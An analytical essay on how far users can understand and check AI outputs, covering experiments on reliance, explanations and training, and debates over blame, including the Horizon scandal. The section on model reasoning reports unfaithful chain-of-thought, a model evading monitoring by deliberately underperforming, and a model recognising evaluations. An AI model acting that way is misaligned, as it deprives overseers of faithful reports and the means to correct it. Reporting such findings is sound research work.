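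Independent testers can help, although they rarely test the exact tasks a user does. Artificial Analysis's questions measure factual recall, so a lawyer can't use a model's low hallucination rate on them to judge how often it will miss a clause in a lease. She needs tests on leases, which a large law firm could run once for all its lawyers. A lawyer who practices alone may have to rely on small samples, which are weak evidence.

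Computational reliabilism gives users little help in weighing the evidence they have. The *State of AI Ethics Report* found its indicators of reliability "quite unclear", and Durán concedes that he has no complete answer for cases where they conflict. Suppose the chemotherapy program did well in a large trial, but the hospital's most experienced oncologist thinks its doses are too high for elderly patients. Both count as evidence under the theory, but it gives no rule for which should prevail. A court that used the theory as a standard of care would have to decide that itself. It could start by asking whether the trial included enough elderly patients, since a trial with few of them would give little reason to overrule the oncologist.

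### Judgment gained from experience

Wood and Rebera answer both problems differently. They argue that experienced people can use opaque systems responsibly through practical judgment, the ability to see what matters in a situation without applying a rule. A user can get to know a system much as a handler gets to know an animal, or as anyone gets to know a new colleague, and learn over time to recognise signs that it is near its limits. If they are right, users can rely on more than averages in a particular case, because they also have knowledge they acquired themselves.

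Wood and Rebera, who mostly discuss military commanders, advise that by default people should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They say users should first have at least a minimal understanding of how the system works, what mistakes it might make and how serious these would be. Someone who understands only a little should restrict the system, for example to a certain area or a few hours, and someone without even that understanding should not use it.

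Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a resource that runs out. A commander who can handle an attack herself should do so. But if she expects the enemy to open a second front, she may let an opaque system shoot down incoming missiles so that she has enough judgment left for her other decisions. They add that people who delegate like this should finish the day with almost none left, since otherwise they delegated too much.

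This last rule makes sense only if people judge better than the system until they are tired. On very hard cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right more than twice as often as the generalists it was tested against, so saving it until the doctor was exhausted would harm patients. The rule also leaves people no spare energy for an emergency at the end of the day.

The comparison with an animal handler is more promising, but it depends on feedback. A handler soon finds out when a dog has lost a trail. A lawyer may not hear about a missed clause for years, and each undetected error will look to her like another success, so her confidence could grow even if her knowledge doesn't. A dog also stays the same animal from week to week, whereas developers may retrain a model within weeks, as Wood and Rebera themselves note. A user's feel for the old version may then mislead her.

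Wood and Rebera want judgment to work alongside technical safeguards and institutional rules, and it works best that way. Error rates can tell a radiologist that a program often fails on patients with metal implants, and experience may help her see that it has failed on a particular scan. If she thinks she has developed this sense, she can test it by writing down which of the program's outputs look wrong to her before anyone knows the right diagnosis. After a few hundred cases, she can compare her list with the program's actual mistakes.

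## Whether users can reach the understanding asked of them

A radiologist can record which of an AI system's outputs look wrong to her and later check whether she was right. Researchers have run many similar experiments, with mostly discouraging results.

Such experiments measure how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The two rates make sense only together, because someone who rejects everything catches every mistake but gains nothing from the system. The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because it is zero for anyone who rejects advice at random.

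In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People using one interface overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. With an interface that gave more information, the two rates were 35.4% and 22.6%, a gap of 12.8 points. The extra information made people agree more often but hardly improved their choice of when to agree. Across the whole experiment, about two-thirds of overrides rejected right advice, compared with the three-quarters expected if people had overridden at random.

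### Readable models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether people who can see how a model computes its outputs notice when it goes wrong. The 3,800 participants, all lay people, estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In each experiment, all participants saw the same flats and essentially the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which added up either two or eight features of the flat.

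People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's price. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version without its formula. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because on average the model's prices were better than their own.

The last test used a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced the flat far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure on their screens corrected the price less than people who could not.

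Later experiments in the series suggest why. When a note pointed out that the flat was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared, so the formula had probably distracted people from noticing this. In another experiment, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

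The participants in the first two experiments earned a flat fee, so they had little reason to try hard. A surveyor would probably have noticed the third bathroom, but because of experience with flats rather than from reading the formula. Rudin also prefers readable models because a defendant's lawyer can see which factors count against her client and object to them, and the results do not affect that reason.

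### Explanations of a single output

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely three possible causes were. In some cases they saw predictions from an ordinary model, and in others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

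| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, and even that could be chance. The results are compatible with anything from a slight further loss to a recovery of seven points. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. A clinician who doesn't know what a highlighted region means can't use it to detect a bias.

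Later research has not changed this picture much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was small enough to be due to chance.

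Explanations in words can do harm too. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly worse, while correct ones did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation. Beginners may be unusually easy to mislead because they know too little medicine to find the flaw in a plausible argument.

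*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of written explanation. The participants, 25 in each group, had finished high school. Each saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves. They all earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

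| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

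In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full written reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. They could therefore tell right from wrong about as well as people who saw arguments for both sides. These results are more favourable to written reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them. The two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a fall of seven points could easily be chance.

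The participants' sense of having understood was unreliable. They were most likely to find the one-sided argument helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found the reasoning unhelpful.

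### Explanations that people can check

Explanations have helped people use an AI's answers well in at least one setting. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people each received ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with an AI model's answers, six of which were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%. Copying the AI every time would have given them 60%.

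People who read the explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the answers. They also corrected more of its wrong answers (47.5%, compared with 27.5%), but still left more than half uncorrected.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. The 27 participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose.

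One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question line by line, whereas to check an explanation of a visual pattern they must return to a puzzle they have already failed to solve. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If they are right, following a system's reasons is useful in practice mainly because it sometimes makes the result easier to check. This theory doesn't explain everything in the LSAT study. People who read explanations by human experts, which were also in words, scored only 55.5%, although each group had just 20 members.

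Professionals can check citations more directly than other kinds of explanation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 questions each to 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors answered, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

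Reading the passages was worthwhile. On questions that three doctors rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But apparent support also misled doctors. In 48 cases, a doctor first answered correctly and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage supported it. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

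The doctors who gave up a right answer were mostly following a sensible policy, since answers supported by passages were usually right. But the system had chosen those passages itself. The engineers who designed Sleipner A had a similar problem, because the software had picked the locations they checked by hand. A doctor who looks up the guideline herself has a more independent check, but this takes more time.

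### Knowing the error rate and using it

A user can learn a system's error rate from one sentence, but acting on it is harder. Cohen and colleagues told the 27 people in their puzzle study that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that rate held for their puzzles, they could have roughly doubled their unaided score by copying every answer. With the AI, they scored only about 12 points higher than they had without it.

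In a larger puzzle study, one group saw the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer. They scored 60.5%, which was not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer. The researchers then applied a simple rule to the same data. It accepted the AI's answer when the model gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This rule scored 69.5%. The researchers devised it after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that people failed to use.

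Experts also rely on wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

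Ten right suggestions in a row are weak evidence of reliability. By the arithmetic used for the lawyer's contract summaries, they rule out only error rates above about 26%, and 24% of the suggestions in the whole set were wrong. The radiologists could have allowed for an error rate that high, but they had no warning that the errors would all come later. Experience helped, presumably because experienced radiologists had firmer views of their own, but even they got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

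The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because a real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust. But the pattern also appears in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a support system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy.

### What training achieves

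The AI Act relies on training to prepare people for these difficulties. Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors trained in AI cope in a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training, far more than most employers offer, in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

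Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with faulty suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three cases with faulty suggestions, it averaged about 28 points on each of them.

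Training therefore did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. It may still have helped, because every participant had received it and the trial could not compare them with untrained doctors, who might have done worse.

Two studies from 2026 compared people with and without training, and both found some improvement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging prompts and answers. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

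Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were right, and they scored modestly higher on the problems. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who had taken the workshop were absent for the test, so some of the difference may reflect which pupils were in each group. The study also did not test whether the habits lasted beyond two days.

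In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 US intelligence analysts to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. An expert spent 30 minutes pointing out telltale patterns in 57 images. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because they became better at recognising real photographs as real. This result is valuable because people can easily learn to suspect every image. But the experiment took place in 2024, and the patterns that identified AI-generated images then may be missing from newer ones.

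Both courses let people work through examples of the judgement they would later have to make. More general teaching may raise scores on AI literacy tests without having the same practical effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group, especially on questions about data and concepts. Their ratings for recognising when AI was trying to persuade them were no different from the control group's, which an employer who measured only the overall score would have missed.

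People who score higher on AI literacy can even be worse at judging their own work. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 LSAT problems with AI. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four. Their average score was close to 13, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. Participants were overconfident even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

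This does not mean that learning about AI makes people worse judges, because Fernandes and colleagues measured the literacy that participants already had. They used a questionnaire on which people rate themselves, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test score too. People who use AI also don't always become overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six test questions they would get right. Those who had used an AI assistant underestimated their scores by about half a question, and those who had not by almost a whole question. The differences between groups could have been due to chance.

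A self-rated literacy score is therefore weak evidence that someone can use AI safely. Clerc and colleagues similarly found that pupils' questionnaire answers did not reliably predict how they behaved with the chatbot.

### What models write about their own reasoning

Many language models now write out reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation that philosophers such as Coeckelbergh want users to have. This reasoning is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it includes what actually led to the answer.

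Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a user would have read an argument for the answer that left out the hint that had changed it.

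Those models are now old, but newer ones have not solved the problem, and training could make it worse. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20 of every 100 tasks and mentions 15 of them in its written reasoning. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for each shortcut it mentions. If the model still takes 20 shortcuts but mentions only 5, anyone reading the reasoning will think its behaviour has improved, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts has risen from 5 to 15.

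OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, which cites the company's safety overview. The model has more control over what it writes in that reasoning. In tests of whether it could evade monitoring, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately performing below its ability. It also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, according to Transformer, an AI newsletter. Most users don't see the original text of the reasoning, because the leading developers show them a summary instead.

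AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, also report on what they have done, and these reports can mislead by omission. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to total a year's expenses from 12 monthly files, but the March file is missing. If the agent reports only a total, its arithmetic may be correct and the total still too low. Asking how the agent adds would not reveal the gap, but the accountant could find it by asking for a list of the files the agent used and counting them.

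### How far developers can explain a model

Developers can look inside a model in ways that users cannot. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path produced a rough estimate of the sum while another produced its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. The paper's method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

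Researchers have had more than a year to improve such methods, but developers still rely heavily on what their models write and do. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists monitoring of all the model's activity, including its written reasoning, among the company's precautions. Apollo Research, an outside tester with early access to Astra, found that the model often recognised when it was being evaluated. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. Developers can often explain particular behaviours, but they cannot give users a dependable account of why a leading model produced any given output.

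### What users can learn, and under what conditions

Most users can learn roughly how an AI system works, probably in a workshop of a few hours. They can also learn to predict the output of a formula with two inputs. They can't understand a large model's computation in detail, and its developers mostly can't either. The evidence for these limits is strong, but the evidence that knowing the mechanism helps people catch mistakes is weak. The workshop for French pupils also taught practical skills, and in the pricing experiments, seeing the formula could make mistakes harder to catch.

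Users can follow a system's reasons if the model is simple enough to read and they have time to read it. With an opaque model, they usually get an explanation whose accuracy they cannot judge from the explanation alone. There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what mattered to its output, but an office using a particular tool has little information about how often this happens. The evidence that image-based explanations fail to protect clinicians from a bad model is moderately strong, since it comes from one large trial and some smaller studies. Studies of explanations in words have had mixed results and mostly small groups.

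A system's reliability is easier to learn about, if someone has measured the current version on similar work. People are much worse at using that figure when they make a decision. There is strong evidence that both lay people and specialists rely on bad advice, though most of it comes from simulated cases. Users may do better if the software flags unusual cases, or if their employer uses the error rates to set a rule for which outputs must be checked, but the evidence for these remedies is weaker.

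Users can check a result if they could do the task themselves, have evidence that the system did not select, and have time to use it. Recording their own answer first may also help, as it seemed to in one of the pricing experiments, but the dermatologists did this too and still gave up right answers. The evidence that checking helps is mostly indirect. Experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than beginners did, and people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on logic questions when they could follow the argument. None of these experiments randomly assigned some professionals to study a tool and others to check its results independently, which would be the most direct way to find out whether studying or checking prevents more harm.

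## Who should answer when the user cannot understand

Users often cannot understand AI systems as well as regulators and philosophers require. Philosophers disagree about who should answer when such a user relies on a wrong output and this harms someone. Some would still blame the user, some would hold the people who chose or built the system responsible, and others think there may be nobody to blame.

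### Blaming the user for relying on the tool

On the first view, relying on something you don't understand is itself the fault. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) gives the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. By then his reflexes are too slow to avoid the accident, but he is responsible because he had control over whether to get drunk. Similarly, a user who can't tell that an output is wrong could have decided not to use the tool. The argument is strong because users of an opaque system can always know that they don't understand it. Steven Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, admitted that he was not familiar with the program that drafted his appeal.

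Stated this broadly, the view implies that too many people are at fault, including every doctor who prescribes lithium. It is more defensible to blame only users who have neither good evidence that a tool is reliable nor a way to check its result. These users put other people's interests at risk without grounds for thinking the risk acceptable.

Zimmerman and Rosen's argument that blame for ignorance must end in a knowing wrong, which philosophers call the regress argument, would excuse most of these users as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it into four claims:

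1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier act that they performed in full awareness.
3. Full awareness means consciously believing, at the time, that the act is wrong all things considered.
4. All this applies to ignorance about morality as well as ignorance about facts.

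Suppose a benefits officer uses a program that flags suspicious cases. She never asks how often it is wrong, and she stops payments to an honest claimant. If she was busy and it never occurred to her that she ought to ask, she is blameless under the argument's first three claims. Under the fourth, she would also be excused if she sincerely believed it was fine to stop payments first and investigate later, unless she was to blame for holding that belief.

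The third claim is the easiest to attack. Zimmerman defends it by arguing that a belief can play a part in someone's reasons only if it is conscious. But a person who goes to the park for a break may also be going because their friends meet there, without thinking about that at the time. The benefits officer may likewise believe that nobody should lose their income because of an untested program, and would say so if asked. She still believes it on a morning when it doesn't cross her mind. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could escape blame by avoiding thinking about what they were doing. Philip Robichaud weakens the requirement in another way. He thinks it is enough that the officer believed she had good reasons to ask about errors, even if she did not think them decisive.

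Some philosophers reject the first claim too. George Sher imagines Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A long argument with the school distracts her, and hours later she finds the dog unconscious. She meant no harm, and leaving the dog for a few minutes was not wrong, so there is no earlier fault. Yet she seems to be to blame. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame her only because they mistake her forgetfulness for a lack of concern. An experiment by Samuel Murray and colleagues suggests otherwise, because participants' judgements depended mainly on whether the person had had a fair opportunity to remember. A lawyer who knows that a tool invents quotations, and forgets on a chaotic afternoon to check one, is in much the same position as Alessandra.

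The regress argument therefore doesn't excuse users who believed they should check, or who had a clear opportunity to realise it. It is more persuasive for a user whose employer told her that experts had tested the program thoroughly, because she may not have doubted the program or had any reason to.

Tracing blame back to the choice of a tool also faces a difficulty that *The Trouble with Tracing* (Vargas, 2005) raises for tracing in general. At 15, a boy called Jeff notices that rude boys get more attention from girls, so he makes himself rude. As a middle-aged manager, he lays off a group of employees rudely, without a thought for their feelings. Most people would hold him responsible. But if he can no longer help being rude, his responsibility must come from his choice at 15, when he couldn't have foreseen that he would ever lay anyone off. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give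 up tracing, revise what they require people to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control of his behaviour. Even if he has, they argue, he only needed to foresee the outcome in general terms. No 15-year-old could foresee that he would dismiss those employees on that day, but Jeff could foresee that becoming rude would lead him to treat some people badly.

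This reply makes it easier to blame users of AI, perhaps too easy. Suppose an architect began using a chatbot for letters in 2024 and now, out of habit, has it summarise fire regulations. In 2024 she couldn't have foreseen that it would leave out a rule about escape stairs, but she could have foreseen that it would sometimes be wrong. If foreseeing such a general risk is enough for blame, people could be to blame for almost any later error made with almost any tool they choose. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, argues that Fischer and Tognazzini's reply does not solve the problem.

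Blame is easier to trace when users know what kind of error to expect. Drunk driving is an easy case because everyone knows, or should know, what alcohol does to drivers. Citations invented by AI are becoming a similar case for lawyers. A failure that an update introduced last week and nobody has reported yet is a much harder case, because users have little reason to expect it.

The view also assumes that the user chose the tool. Suppose the benefits officer's manager requires her to use the program and counts how many claims she clears each day. She could refuse, but she might lose her job. Whether we can expect her to refuse depends on how much harm she has reason to fear. A nurse should refuse to give a dose that she believes is lethal, whatever the consequences for her, but it would be unreasonable to expect a clerk to resign just because nobody has told her a program's error rate. The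 officer is still responsible for what she can control, such as reporting the mistakes she notices and not claiming to have checked cases that she hasn't. But if the fault lies in choosing to rely on a tool without good evidence, the fault is the manager's.

### Moral crumple zones

On a second view, responsibility belongs to the people with the knowledge and power to prevent the harm, who are often not the users. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident involving an automated system, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator can become a moral crumple zone by absorbing the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

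One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that removed heat from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't help because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The control room also had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

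Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but the plant's design meant they were acting on wrong information. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and chose not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose is the correct response to a stall, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

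Airbus already knew the sensors could freeze on this model and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish also points to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not pilots can realistically use that time, so only the pilot can have failed. An employer could similarly define an AI system as safe so long as a person approves each output.

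An operator can be a crumple zone and still be at fault. Recovering from a stall is basic flying, and Elish agrees that the pilots at first had enough information and time to do it. Blaming one party also doesn't require blaming another less. If a hospital buys an untested program and a doctor ignores an obvious mistake in its output, the hospital's fault doesn't reduce the doctor's. The idea of a crumple zone is still a good reason to investigate everyone else before blaming the operator.

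The view also has trouble when knowledge and power belong to different people. A software company may know most about where its program fails but have no say in which patients a hospital uses it on. The hospital's director makes that choice but may understand the program less well than the doctors do. One response is to hold people responsible for not sharing what they know, or for not asking. The company should have told the hospital about the failures, and the director should have asked about them before signing the contract.

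Operators don't always take the blame. In the Therac-25 overdoses of the 1980s, the screen wrongly indicated that the radiation machine had delivered no dose, so technicians gave more. Elish notes that only patients' reports of pain could have alerted them to the fault. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, when blaming a visible operator is the simplest story to tell.

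### The Post Office and Horizon

British courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters because they trusted the records of a computer system that the accused could not inspect. Subpostmasters run local post offices, mostly as independent business people. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters.

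Subpostmasters could print reports and lists of transactions and count their own cash. But in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case the High Court decided in 2019, experts for both sides agreed that subpostmasters would find some causes of a shortfall difficult or impossible to identify, because those causes lay in systems behind the one at the counter. Fujitsu could also change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Helpline staff told many subpostmasters who called that nobody else was having such problems. The judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times.

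A subpostmaster could count the cash without relying on the Horizon computer system, but the count could only show that the cash did not match Horizon's figure. Theft would have produced the same mismatch as a bug. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could distinguish the two, so even a diligent subpostmaster could not have identified the cause.

The courts made this worse because they presume, under the common law of England and Wales, that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly until Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 in 1999. After that, a defendant who blamed Horizon had to produce some evidence of a fault, but the Post Office, which was prosecuting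 them, held most of that evidence. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon's reliability.

More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Someone who saw the national figures could have asked whether subpostmasters had suddenly become dishonest or the new system was at fault, but a subpostmaster who saw only one branch could not.

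In May 2024, Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in bulk, but it left out those from about 100 cases that the Department for Work and Pensions had brought over alleged benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that reviews of these prosecutions were still delayed in July 2026. Fewer than 30 other cases involve Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

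Reform of the presumption has been slow. The government asked for evidence about it in January 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69 (reproduced on Parallel Parliament). In March she proposed a milder rule, which would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

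The best argument for keeping the presumption is that nearly every trial now involves computer evidence, such as text messages, and proving that every device worked would take up a lot of court time. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, replied that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements and their criminal courts still function. He also had the impression that the minister meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, according to Parallel Parliament.

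Those rules may have limited effect. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence, but the committee agreed at that meeting that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers also belongs to the common law, so the rules may not be able to abolish it, though they might make it easier for defendants to challenge a computer's output.

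Horizon was ordinary software, and an engineer with access to it could find its bugs. With a trained AI system, even the developer may be unable to explain why it produced a particular output. Baroness Kidron, who raised AI in the March debate, asked how someone could contest a system's output without proper access to the system. For AI, access may not be enough, and a defendant might also need the system's error rates and a chance to test it on similar cases.

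### Feeling responsible without a real choice

A person who approves an AI system's outputs may feel responsible for them even if nothing they could do would change the result. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system had already greyed out any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

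In the first nine videos, the available actions always included the right one. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash.

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. Every group rated the developer's responsibility similarly. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that ratings of the AI did not change either, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

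People who were given a single action also decided faster and made better decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI left them only the right answer. Reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve decisions. In this experiment, the restriction that made the drone safer also made people feel less responsible.

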